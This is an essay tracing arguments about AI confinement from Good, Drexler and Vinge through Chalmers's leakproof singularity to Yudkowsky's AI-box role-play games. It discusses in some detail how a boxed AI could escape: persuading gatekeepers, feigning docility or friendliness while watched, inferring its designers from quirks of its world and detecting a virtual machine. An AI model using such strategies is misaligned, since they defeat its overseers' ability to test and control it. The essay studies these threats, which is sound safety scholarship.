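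## Docility and thinking speed: arguments about confinement from 1965 to 2000

Lampson and the researchers who followed him relied on a supervisor written by people, whereas I. J. Good relied on the machine to explain how to control it. In 1965, eight years before Lampson's note, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected an intelligence explosion to follow. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the first such machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

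### Good's proviso

Gizmodo, a technology website, points out that people who quote this passage often leave out the condition. Good thought the condition deserved more attention, and in the longer extract in the flyingpenguin blog post *Good 1964*, he calls it curious that so few people make the point outside science fiction.

The condition reverses the usual order in computer security, where designers set a program's limits before they run it. Good's builders run the machine first, then ask it what the limits should be, and they have to trust the answer. A machine that only seemed docile could describe a method of control with a hidden flaw, and people who couldn't have found the method themselves might well miss the flaw.

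On a more charitable reading, the machine only has to be docile for a while. It cooperates at first, and before it stops, its builders learn from it how to control it and its more capable successors. That isn't circular, but something other than the machine's own advice must make it docile at the start. Vinge doubted that it would be docile. He thought Good had described the runaway growth in intelligence correctly but hadn't pursued its most disturbing consequences. In Vinge's view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

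Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Cutting the power doesn't depend on the machine's advice, but Turing expected that humans would feel greatly humbled even if this worked.

Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, returned to the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine and suggested starting an association to deal with them. He discussed unplugging the machine, and he imagined a computer spreading propaganda against its opponents, whom he called "Ludditeniks". Such a computer might not need to protect its power cable, because it could influence the people who decide whether to unplug it.

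### Drexler's sealed laboratories

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler worried about nanotechnology. He used "assembler" to mean a molecular machine that builds objects by positioning individual atoms and molecules. A replicator can also build copies of itself, and a single dangerous one loose in an unprepared world could be a disaster. But scientists would still want to experiment with assemblers they could program freely, so Drexler designed a sealed laboratory for these experiments.

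Drexler's laboratory is a computer accessory the size of a thumb. Fine wires run from a computer in its base to a work space at the centre of a sphere. The work space is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. From the inside out, the layers around it are sensors, a small shell, a demolition charge, insulation, a thick shell of diamond composite and more sensors. If anything punctures either layer of sensors, the charge burns in a fraction of a second and destroys the contents, while the diamond shell holds in the pressure. Drexler designed it "to let out information, but not dangerous replicators or dangerous tools".

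The small scale makes confinement easier. *Unbounding the Future*, a later book that the Foresight Institute publishes on its website, compares a wall one centimetre thick around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across to a wall kilometres thick around a person.

Information can still describe something dangerous, so Drexler added another barrier. Designs would leave the laboratory only as data, and the public would review their safety. Limited assemblers, which can make only what they are already programmed to make, would then build the approved designs outside. Drexler thought this pause between design and release would help people avoid deadly surprises. If people treated a confined AI's output the same way, nobody would act on it until others had examined it.

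Vinge credits Drexler with the view that rules or physical confinement could make superhuman machines safe to use. However, Drexler's chapter on sealed laboratories is about containing replicators, and his reasons for trusting AI are different. He expected a reliable AI system to have many parts of diverse design. Some would propose ideas, others would criticise them, as scientists do, and some would act as a conscience by rejecting proposed actions on ethical grounds. People would also use intelligent machines "to check and balance one another". Drexler counted speed as a safety feature too, since systems that think a million times faster than people "will have more time for second thoughts". He concluded that people could probably make AI systems trustworthy, at least by human standards.

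Together, these ideas make a better case for confinement than the sealed laboratory alone. A superhuman designer would work behind walls that only information can cross. Reviewers would check its designs before anyone built anything from them. The reviewers would include independent AI systems as fast as the designer, so human slowness would matter less.

Some of Drexler's remarks count against this extension, though. He considered simple replicators easy to contain because they have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. Keeping people from stealing assemblers would be harder, he wrote, because the opponents would be intelligent, and no fixed wall would withstand "large-scale, organized malice". A hostile superintelligence is more like the thieves than the replicators. It would also write the designs that the reviewers had to judge, so it could choose what went down the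 wires. The reviewing machines would have to be trustworthy too, which brings back Good's assumption of docility. The assumption is weaker here, because a bad design would get through only if several different machines failed to stop it, but those machines might share a flaw or have a reason to cooperate.

### Vinge's prisoner

Vinge asks readers to imagine being confined to a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that over a period of years, in the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that "would incidentally set you free".

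Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The masters receive some information from the prisoner.
2. They act on at least some of the advice they receive.
3. The prisoner thinks so much faster that it has years to prepare advice that the masters receive within minutes.
4. The prisoner wants to get out, or has some other goal that getting out would serve.
5. Some advice would both look helpful to the masters and lead to the prisoner's release, and a mind of human quality could find it in the time available.

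Vinge states the third premise and leaves most of the rest to the reader's intuition. The word "incidentally" suggests that the advice could be useful, and that the release would be a side effect of following it. Such advice would leave through a legitimate channel. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, the prisoner instead comes up with "a way to escape", which would also cover a technical flaw in the walls. Vinge's sources include Good and Drexler but not Lampson.

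A factor of a million has these effects:

| Time outside | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 31.5 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | about 57,500 years |

If the prisoner needed ten years to work out a plan, the masters would have a little over five minutes to notice that something was wrong. They could not supervise the machine by watching it and stepping in when it misbehaved, so any limits would have to be in place before it started, or operate automatically.

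### What speed adds, and what it leaves unchanged

A prisoner that thinks faster can't send more words through the same channel, but it has longer to choose each one. Suppose a master reads the prisoner's messages for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute, which is 120,000 words a day. If the prisoner lives through a million days for each of the master's, it can spend about eight days on each word. Restricting it to one 500-word page a day would let less information out but would give the prisoner five and a half years per word. A narrow channel is therefore a weak defence against a prisoner that needs only one persuasive paragraph.

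The prisoner would also have to learn about its masters at their pace. If a reply took ten minutes, the prisoner would wait 19 years for it. It could prepare for every reply it could think of, but it could not work out by thinking alone which one was coming. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay, including one in which the philosopher Max More made a similar point about fast minds in general. More argued that a superfast intelligence of human quality would still need the cooperation of slower minds, and would have to run experiments and wait for the results. He added that it would keep its human limits, including a restricted ability to follow long chains of reasoning.

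More also thought that such a machine would have trouble changing the world by itself, because it would need money and would have to work mostly at the pace of slower organisations. If so, people might have some time to respond after an escape, which would make an escape less dangerous but no less likely.

The operators of a computer could normally pause their prisoner, an option Vinge's masters lack. They could run the machine for 0.6 seconds, giving it a week to think, then freeze it and spend a month studying its answer. If they also erased its memory between questions, in the spirit of Lampson's memoryless rule, it could not build up a plan from one run to the next. But useful work takes thinking time too. A problem that needed a century of thought would take nearly an hour of running time, and the operators might not be able to tell how much of that century the machine had spent on the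 problem.

The masters in Vinge's story of a prisoner confined to a house may also refuse advice that they cannot check. They could accept only answers that are easier to verify than to find, such as mathematical proofs, or use Drexler's fast reviewers, which would be no slower than the prisoner. Vinge's premise that the masters act on the advice is therefore a prediction about people. It is plausible if they keep the prisoner for its advice and are in a hurry, but it does not follow from the difference in thinking speed alone. Role-playing trials such as Yudkowsky's provide some evidence on whether a gatekeeper can keep refusing to release an AI.

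The prisoner's motive is another weak point, since the story relies on the reader's own wish to be free. Nick Bostrom, in Hanson's collection, called it a mistake to think that a being would revolt as soon as it was intelligent enough. He argued that this tendency is at most a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. He thought it would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, but confinement is meant to guard against such mistakes. And if extra resources help with almost any goal, as Bostrom and Omohundro later argued, a machine could have a reason to leave without any desire for freedom.

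The prisoner in the story also starts with a good deal of knowledge, such as how doors work and what the masters are like. A program might start with much less, and Chalmers's leakproof singularity depends on keeping its knowledge limited.

Vinge's claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" is stronger than his analogy supports. The analogy is a good argument that confinement would fail if the masters kept the machine running, talked to it freely and followed advice they did not understand. Masters who limited its running time and rejected anything they couldn't verify would be much harder to exploit, although they would also get less out of the machine.

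### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in Vinge's example is only a human mind running fast, which he called "weak superhumanity". He thought such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He suggested a reason in a later passage on immortality, saying that a mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. At a million times human speed, 3,000 years pass in a little over a day. The prisoner might therefore not have unlimited time to plan, but it would still have far more than the few years that Vinge's argument requires.

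"Strong superhumanity" means a mind that is better as well as faster. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say exactly what this would be like. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life, though rewiring the mind first might give a different result. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's collection, made the same point about hardware. If programmers could model only the intelligence of a small insect, a millionfold increase in memory and speed would let them run many insect-level minds very fast, but would not make those minds more intelligent.

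The distinction matters for confinement because the best defences against a fast mind give people time. People could in principle work through the advice of a mind of human quality, however long it took, so freezing the machine lets its masters catch up. With a strongly superhuman mind, they might study one of its designs for years and still not understand why it worked. Vinge used only the weaker kind of mind to argue against confinement, presumably because he thought it was enough.

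Hanson disagreed with Vinge about how much people could understand. He argued that goldfish do not understand humans because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas human language and reasoning are general enough to describe many kinds of minds, including more capable ones. If understanding a new mind required new concepts, he saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain them to people. Groups also understand things that no single member does. If Hanson is right, people could check even strongly superhuman advice piece by piece, given enough people and time. But this assumes that the explanation is honest, and checking it might take far longer than anyone was willing to wait.

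### Rules, rivals and the argument from competition

Vinge also considered restrictions built into the machine, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He found the dream of a willing and immensely capable servant wonderful, but he argued that competition would prevent it. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and people competing with one another would favour the more capable and more dangerous machines.

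Unlike the argument about the house, this one allows that the restrictions might work. It also applies to physical confinement, although Vinge directed it at rules. A company whose machine can only send out one reviewed page a day will be slower than a rival whose machine can act for itself. Vinge thought laws would not help, because the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so large that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

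In Hanson's collection, Yudkowsky raised another objection to rules, that they might not restrain the machine at all. An instruction to serve humans fails if the machine can come to count robots as "humans" or to take "serve" to mean something terrible. He thought elaborate safeguards would only make the malfunctions worse. If he was right, machines with rules might be weaker than their rivals and no safer.

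Good eventually came to a view close to Vinge's. He opened his 1965 paper, as Gizmodo notes, by stating that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He later suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival", and he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

The argument from competition is incomplete, however, because an unrestricted machine gives its owner an advantage only while it does what the owner wants. If it pursues other goals once free, the rival who released it also loses, so a competitor who understood this would have a selfish reason to keep the restrictions. Competition is dangerous mainly when rivals disagree about the risk, or when each thinks it might release its machine without losing control of it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar argument from James Miller, that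 the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, because each reasons that if it does not take a risk, somebody else might take it first.

The size of the first developer's lead also matters. Drexler assumed that a "leading force", probably controlled by one or more governments, would develop assemblers before anyone else and could take precautions while it was ahead. With automated engineers working a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would allow a million years of design work, which the leader could use to develop defences. But he did not expect containment to last. He wrote that sealed laboratories and secrecy would only delay independent development, and that stopping it indefinitely would require totalitarian policing, a cure "roughly as dangerous as the disease". Drexler and Vinge therefore disagreed more about whether temporary containment was worthwhile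 than about whether containment could be permanent.

After rejecting confinement, Vinge turned to what he called intelligence amplification, making people more capable through better computers, networks and interfaces. He had hoped this would be clearly safer than building a separate superhuman machine, but in the end he was sure only that it might provide more options. He also worried that amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite".

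Sotala and Yampolskiy are more hopeful about restricting AI. They point out that countries have successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement, although they expect AGI to be harder to detect than nuclear weapons, which need a large infrastructure. They list both regulation and confinement among the most promising medium-term measures, and the two would support each other. If every developer had to confine its machines, none would fall behind its rivals by doing so.

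## Chalmers's leakproof singularity

Chalmers considered a stricter kind of confinement than the one in Vinge's story, where the prisoner knows about its masters and has years to think about them. In Chalmers's version, an AI develops in a simulated world and nobody tells it that anything exists outside. He presented the idea in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and devoted a section of *The Singularity* to it a year later. He concluded there that a superintelligence that wanted to leave such a world would almost certainly get out, but that people should still build their early AI systems in one.

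### Internal and external constraints

Chalmers (2010) divides the precautions designers might take into internal constraints, which concern the AI's structure, and external constraints, which concern its relations with humans.

One internal constraint is to build an AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. Chalmers thought this might be a useful first step but did not expect it to last. Somebody would eventually build AI with capacities like ours, if only by emulating a human brain. He therefore assumes that AI systems have values, meaning goals, desires and preferences of any kind, and asks how designers could choose good ones. Designers could also give the first systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before the next one existed.

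All of these precautions could fail. Even an AI with good values might have to build a powerful successor in a crisis, with no time to get the successor's values right. A system could also be dangerous without being hostile. Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run if it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence. People would therefore need some protection while they checked that a system was benign.

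An untested AI with a robot body would be especially risky because it might compete with people for space and energy, and it could physically hurt them. Designers could limit its strength and its needs, but Chalmers preferred to avoid sharing a physical environment with it. In a virtual world, the AI could do whatever it liked without acting directly on ours, and people could examine its behaviour and internal processing in many environments.

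Ideally, nothing would leak out of this world. Its designers would choose its laws so that no action inside it could open a way out. Chalmers calls this rule "no red pills", after the pill that lets people trapped in a simulation leave it in the film *The Matrix*. AI+ systems might even develop into AI++ inside this world, while people outside watched to see whether the inhabitants were benign.

Simulated laws are only as reliable as the program that implements them. Video game players, for example, may find a sequence of moves that takes them through a wall that is impenetrable under the game's rules. Chalmers does not discuss such faults, and his main objection would apply even if the simulator had none.

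### "Impossible, or at least pointless"

Chalmers writes that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". To be useful or even interesting to us, an AI must have some effect on us, and at a minimum we must be able to observe it. But when we observe a virtual world, some information passes from it into ours and affects us. Preventing all leaks would therefore mean never looking at the virtual world, which would leave little reason to run it.

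"Pointless" is the more accurate word, since people can run a simulation and never look at it. Chalmers suggested in 2012 that simulations nobody observes might pose little danger, at least to superintelligent simulators.

The argument also relies on Chalmers's broad use of "leak", which, unlike Lampson's, includes the information that the observers set out to collect. Biologists who watch a simulated ant colony also receive information from it, but nobody would call that a security failure. So far, Chalmers has shown that an observed AI affects us, but not that the effect is dangerous.

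*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives another reason why complete confinement would be pointless. A machine denied all information about the real world can't help with any real-world problem, so a useful machine needs at least something like the contents of an introductory physics textbook. This seems slightly too strong, because an AI that knew nothing about our world could still prove a useful theorem. Chalmers also wanted the virtual world mainly for testing, which can be worthwhile even if the AI never solves a problem for anyone.

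### From watching to letting out

The danger rests on a further assumption, that humans control release. The creators of a virtual world will presumably keep some way to let its inhabitants out. They might connect an AI to the internet, let it operate machinery or build it a body, and many of the benefits of AI+ may depend on such access. So even if the simulator has no faults, the world stays closed only as long as the people who control release choose to keep it closed, and what they observe may change their minds.

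Chalmers imagines an AI+ telling its gatekeepers how it could cure diseases, end poverty, or save people who would otherwise die in the coming days and months. The last offer would put the gatekeepers under pressure, since each day of delay would seem to let more people die. He expects an AI++ to go further and reverse-engineer human psychology to find out which messages would get it released. In a footnote he cites Yudkowsky's role-playing experiments, though his argument does not depend on them.

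Refusing to talk to the AI would not solve the problem if it knew about us in some other way. An AI++ with access to human texts could model much of our psychology from them, then behave in ways that would make anyone watching want to let it out. Chalmers gives no example, but an AI++ that had read about cancer might make great progress towards a cure inside its own world as observers watched, then stop for lack of data that only a real laboratory could supply.

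Chalmers therefore adds a second requirement, that information must not leak in. People should not communicate directly with the AI or give it access to information about them. Chalmers worried that the AI could use what it learned to influence its guards. Lampson's rules restrict only what comes out of a confined program, which needs the customer's data to do its job.

Nobody can keep the AI completely ignorant, however, because the design of its world would reveal something about the people who made it. If every distance in the world were a multiple of one smallest length, a physicist living there might suspect that it ran on a digital computer. If the inhabitants kept finding puzzles of increasing difficulty, they might suspect that somebody was testing them. The puzzles would be the more useful clue to an AI planning its release, because they would indicate what the designers wanted.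 Chalmers recommends minimizing such quirks and any other hint that somebody designed the world, but he thinks an AI++ might well find some that its designers had missed. He jokes that the simulated world might have an "unintelligent design" movement, which would look for evidence of its creators' weaknesses.

Experience with ordinary software supports him on this point. In a comment on David Wood's *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009), a blog post about Chalmers's talk, a reader called gwern pointed out that programs have often been able to detect whether they were running on a virtual machine. Gwern also expected that a world complex enough to grow an AI would need constant data and repairs. Each repair would be a new input from outside, and the AI might notice it.

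Even in a world without quirks, an AI++ could guess that it might have designers and choose a strategy that would work on designers of various sorts. Chalmers has now considered four situations, and his confidence differs between them:

| Situation of the AI++ | Way out | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| It talks with people | It persuades them to release it | If it wants to leave, it will |
| It cannot talk, but has human texts | It behaves so that observers choose to release it | It can do this if people are observing |
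| It knows only its own world | It infers or guesses what its designers are like | It might find a strategy that works |
| Nobody observes it | It cannot influence any observers | There is no point in running it |

### Two conclusions about different systems

Chalmers concludes from these cases that a leakproof singularity is an unattainable ideal. He writes that if a superintelligence in any virtual world "wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

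Chalmers then argues that people should try to approximate the leakproof ideal. The prospects are better with the early stages of AI and AI+, which may not be able to read their designers' minds from a few quirks. If people avoid red pills and communication, he thinks they can reasonably expect at least an initial period when they can observe these systems without giving them control over our world. He considers this method not foolproof but almost certainly safer than building AI with a physical body, and writes that we "should certainly design AI in virtual worlds".

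Chalmers's pessimistic conclusion has spread more widely than his recommendation. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, quotes an earlier work that uses his phrase "impossible, or at least pointless" as an example of a general consensus that nobody can maintain confinement. Chalmers wrote those words about a perfectly leakproof world, and on the next page he recommended an imperfect one.

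His recommendation has limits. A robot is an easy standard to beat, and Chalmers does not compare the virtual world with other ways of keeping an AI away from machinery, such as running it on an isolated computer without a simulated environment. People would also have to recognise when an AI+ was turning into an AI++, because he expects the method to stop working then. In a footnote about when to decide whether to leave a simulation in isolation, he suggests that the tipping point may come when the systems start to design others as intelligent as themselves, which would be a fairly early warning if someone noticed it.

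### Minds outside their own physics

A virtual world would also slow an intelligence explosion. Its inhabitants can think only as fast as the computer running it allows, and they cannot add processors to that computer from inside. If the designers simulate something like an entire physical world, most of the computing power may go to simulating the environment. Simulating a brain down to its microphysics would take even more computing power.

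Chalmers suggests an arrangement that takes less computation and that many video games already use. One process simulates a world with fairly simple physics, and separate processes run the minds of its inhabitants. A character may have a head in the simulated world, but no thinking happens inside it. If the inhabitants dissected one another, they would presumably not find their brains. Chalmers thinks they would probably come to believe in some version of Cartesian dualism, the doctrine that the mind is separate from the physical body, which would be more or less true in their case.

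This arrangement saves computing power and makes it harder for the inhabitants to improve themselves. A human-level AI could try to edit its own mind if that mind were a file on a computer in its simulated world, but it has no such file to edit when its mind runs separately from that world's physics. The inhabitants could still build computers and write new AI programs for them, but those programs would run slowly, because the main computer would have to simulate every part of the machines they ran on. To improve themselves directly, the inhabitants would need special access to their own mental processes, which only the designers could grant.

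Chalmers therefore thinks that an intelligence explosion inside a virtual world may be limited, at least while our own computing power is limited, and that this may be a good thing. People could examine early AI and AI+ systems carefully without worrying that an AI++ would emerge before they had finished. His recommendation depends partly on these limits, because if isolation works for AI+ but fails for AI++, it helps that isolated systems cannot easily get from one to the other.

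### Switching off, slowing down and letting out

If the systems turned out to have undesirable properties, people could leave them in isolation. But people might not be entitled to switch the simulation off, because Chalmers says that would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants were conscious. He proposes slowing the simulation's clock instead, while people work on different systems in other virtual worlds. The inhabitants wouldn't notice, since their thoughts would slow down along with everything else.

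Slowing a simulation down may not avoid the moral problem. At a billionth of its normal speed, it would take 2.7 million years to run what it used to run in a day, and no computer will last that long, so the slowdown would in effect end the inhabitants' lives. But people could reverse it if they changed their minds, whereas they could not reverse a deletion.

Some critics object to the confinement itself. Martin Budden, another reader of Wood's post, found the idea of caging an intelligence repugnant, however comfortable the cage. Wood replied that people will feel similar unease about every way of producing more advanced AI, and that this was a reason to reflect more rather than to stop. His later article *Bursting out of Confinement* (Wood, 2023) compares the moral objection with an objection to slavery, and gives the usual answer that locking a garden spade in a shed does not wrong the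 spade. That answer works only if the AI is not conscious, and Chalmers's definitions leave open whether it is.

Chalmers suggested that if the systems seemed likely to be helpful, people might remove the barriers in stages. They would first allow limited communication, then later connect the systems to bodies or machines in our world and give them access to their own code. The systems would therefore have to behave well in conversation before they could act physically or rewrite themselves. Chalmers hoped this would give people at least some control over the intelligence explosion.

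Strict isolation makes the first stage harder to judge. An AI that has never heard of humans has no attitude towards them, so observers can see only how it treats the other inhabitants of its world. It may be kind to them and have no interest in us. People would learn how it felt about humans only after they started talking to it, which would also give it its first chance to influence them. Budden expected that an intelligence raised in isolation would see us as its jailers, whereas one that grew up in contact with us might see us as rather dim-witted parents and feel some affection. The limits on communication might still hold against an AI+ while people found out, but the plan would not help much if the system had already become an AI++.

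### Whether influence amounts to control

Chalmers's premise that observation affects us is hard to dispute, but an AI could control its observers only by predicting which behaviour would lead them to release it, and then producing that behaviour. Wood reports that in the talk Chalmers wanted to prevent the AI from seeing how people reacted to it. The AI then could not learn by trial and error how to influence them.

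The observers can also decide in advance how they will respond. For example, they could agree that nothing they see in the first ten years will lead to a release. A moving performance in the third year would then lead to a release only if it persuaded them to break the agreement. Chalmers would presumably answer that an AI++ could find such a performance.

That answer assumes that such a performance exists. Intelligence helps a player find a winning move only if the game has one. However intelligent a machine is, it cannot beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, because the opponent can always force a draw. In chess, a stronger player nearly always finds a way to win. Getting past a gatekeeper through open conversation seems closer to chess, because there are an enormous number of possible messages and it would be surprising if none of them worked on a typical person. The task is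 much harder for an AI that knows nothing about its observers and never hears from them.

Chalmers writes that an AI++ that knows only its own world "might" use quirks of design and "might" devise a strategy for getting out. A few lines later he concludes that it almost certainly will escape. He makes a good case for that conclusion about an AI++ that communicates with people or has read their texts. For one in a carefully sealed world, he shows only that escape is possible and that nobody could be confident of preventing it.

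How much an AI++ could learn from a few quirks is therefore crucial. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that it could learn a great deal. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After about seven weeks, people have a little over four million bits, which encode a picture. Ten years later another picture arrives, and then more. From these, scientists work out the physics of the world outside their own and conclude that they are living in a simulation. Eventually they understand the slow-witted aliens running it, persuade them to provide internet access, and take over.

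The story is fiction, so it cannot show that such inferences would succeed, but Yudkowsky uses it to explain their limits. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. A bit uncorrelated with a fact carries no information about it. If there were a million equally likely accounts of how the observers make decisions, twenty bits of relevant evidence could be enough to identify the right one, while five would leave about 31,000. A simulated world might easily contain billions of bits of evidence about the computer it runs on, but far fewer about the people who decide whether to release anyone.

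The aliens also break Chalmers's rules. They send pictures of their own world, teach the prisoners to talk, and then connect them to a network. The prisoners live through half a billion years in three alien days, so they run about 60 billion times as fast as their captors, compared with a million times for Vinge's prisoner. People running a virtual world could withhold pictures and keep the clock slow. The story therefore supports Chalmers's warning about letting information in, but gives less support to his claim that an AI++ would escape from a world where people had followed that warning.

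### The more hopeful version of 2009

At the summit, Chalmers had presented the leakproof singularity as something closer to a plan. According to Wood, he described four ways of extending intelligence beyond the human level. He called direct programming "really hard" and learning "still hard", and he thought brain emulation was not extendible. He favored the fourth, simulated evolution, which he said was "where my money is". In *The Singularity and Simulation*, the philosopher Richard Brown gives Chalmers's reason, from a later version of the talk in New York. Evolution had already produced intelligence by chance, so adding some deliberate design to the process ought to produce better results.

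Wood reports that Chalmers considered simulated evolution, which needs a simulated world, both the safest and the most plausible route to AI++. The rules were to create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills or external input, and go slow. Chalmers told the audience that the "key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". In the published paper, he advises only to "minimize" input and treats the leakproof world as an unattainable ideal. He also recommends starting with AI based on human minds, if possible, and warns that systems that evolved by reproducing successfully are not especially likely to defer to another species.

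The change may have been partly in emphasis. Darren Reynolds, who also commented on Wood's post a few days after the summit, understood Chalmers to have said that a leakproof simulation would be very difficult to build and pointless if built.

*Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, Ronald Bailey's report on the summit for Reason, describes the proposal as running a self-improving AI in a leakproof environment and letting it out if it turns out to be nice. At the summit, the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that people would have to look inside to find out whether the AI was nice, and that it would then become aware of them and manipulate them, perhaps by pretending to be friendly. People can look without alerting the AI by copying the computer's memory and studying the copy, which changes nothing in the simulation. But an AI that only suspected it was being observed would still have a reason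 to pretend, and it would need to know little about its observers except what they were likely to approve of. Chalmers's plan to examine the AI's processing as well as its behaviour might expose the pretence, if people understood the processing well enough.

Selection could produce the same result in an AI that suspected nothing. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reports that Chalmers wanted to adjust the simulated world so that it favoured "pro-human traits" and drove anti-human tendencies to extinction. To do that, people would have to watch the inhabitants and change the world to favour the ones they liked. Every change would carry information about human preferences into the simulation. Over many generations, the inhabitants would evolve traits that appealed to their observers, much as flowers evolved to attract bees without knowing that bees exist. Those traits might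 include both real kindness and behaviour that only looked kind from outside.

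## The human gatekeeper as a way out

Vinge's prisoner offers "helpful advice", and Chalmers's AI++ works out which messages would get it released. Both would get out by influencing a person rather than by exploiting a technical flaw. Security engineers call this social engineering, which means getting past a system by persuading someone with legitimate access to it. If a caller talks a help-desk worker into resetting somebody else's password, the software works as designed when it allows the reset, because the worker has permission to reset passwords.

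Organisations defend themselves by training staff and by limiting what they can decide. A bank may require two employees to approve a large transfer, so that persuading one of them isn't enough to move the money. But nobody can prove that a trained employee will never give in, the way the seL4 team proved properties of its code.

In Lampson's problem, no one decides whether to release the service program, but an AI under test has a gatekeeper who does, because the test is meant to establish whether it is safe to release. In 2002, some people on a mailing list about advanced AI wanted to build an AI and confine it until it convinced them that it was friendly, according to a summary by Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Under that plan, persuading the gatekeeper would be the approved way out, and a dangerous AI could use it too. Yudkowsky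 thought that digital and physical security would not help, because the AI could influence the people around it.

### The AI-box experiments

Some supporters of confinement answered that they could always refuse to release the AI. Yudkowsky offered to test this in a role-playing game over a private text chat. He would play the AI, the other person would play the gatekeeper, and they would talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

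He announced the first two games in *AI-Box Experiments* and described three more in the essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had started offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted some offers after checking that the players could afford to lose.

| Game | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if the AI stays in | Released |
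| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if the AI stays in | Released |
| Third game | Not named | Gatekeeper pays a larger sum if the AI gets out | Released |
| Fourth game | Not named | As in the third game | Not released |
| Fifth game | Not named | As in the third game | Not released |

Yudkowsky stopped after the two losses, writing that he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

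The players in the first two games had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Afterwards Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the test, and stated that he had followed the AI's side of it in both games. Its main rules are:

- The AI player may say anything within the story but may not offer real money or any other real-world inducement.
- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. Nor does getting them to accept a blueprint or grant limited internet access, even if a real AI could obviously use it to escape.
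- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or for none.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the story. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one as soon as the AI player says so, and cannot reply that it failed.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has full authority to release the AI and may not consult friends during the game.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

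Yudkowsky told the mailing list that secrecy was "part of the point", because people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them and go on believing they were safe. Secrecy also spares both players embarrassment.

### What five games can show

The games were a reply to the claim that a person who had firmly decided not to release the AI could not be persuaded to do so. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to confine a superhuman AI and said they could not imagine how it might persuade them. According to his essay, the second gatekeeper knew that the first had given in and was still certain that nothing could change his own mind. The players in the high-stakes games seemed to Yudkowsky more curious than convinced that they would refuse. The evidence against the claim therefore rests mainly on two people who were sure they would refuse but released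 the AI.

Two people are enough to refute a claim that this could never happen. And if a human player with two hours and nothing real to offer can sometimes succeed, a machine that is more persuasive and has more time should succeed at least as often under otherwise the same conditions.

The games cannot show how often gatekeepers give in. Three of the five gatekeepers released the AI, or 60 percent, but even if they had been a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 percent. They were not a random sample, and Yudkowsky played the AI every time. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have played since, with wins on both sides. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of a defeat, so Yudkowsky is not the only person who has won as the AI.

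The results also do not show why the gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky has said only that there was no special trick and that he "did it the hard way". A gatekeeper might have accepted an argument about AI, grown tired, or wanted to help publicise a danger that both players took seriously. The reason matters for guarding a real AI, because shorter shifts would help against tiredness but not against a good argument. The secrecy also prevents anyone from using the games to train guards.

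Sceptics raised some of these problems at once. Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list, called the protocol ridiculous and asked what would stop the AI player from lying, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and must personally announce the release. An AI player therefore can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and getting that consent "shows something in itself". This answers the objection about a dishonest AI player, but the two players could still cooperate to produce a striking result.

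Hal Finney, another member, wanted third parties to question the gatekeeper in public before the game and suggest reasons to keep the AI confined. If the gatekeeper still released it, readers would at least know how committed that person had been. This would have made the results more convincing without revealing anything said during the game. Yudkowsky added the suggestion to his page.

Other readers could not see why the gatekeeper's task was difficult. One forum user, quoted in Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that a gatekeeper could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. The protocol forbids this, but a real guard could do it, and it would probably work. It would also make the AI useless, so the rule is fair for testing gatekeepers who want something from the machine.

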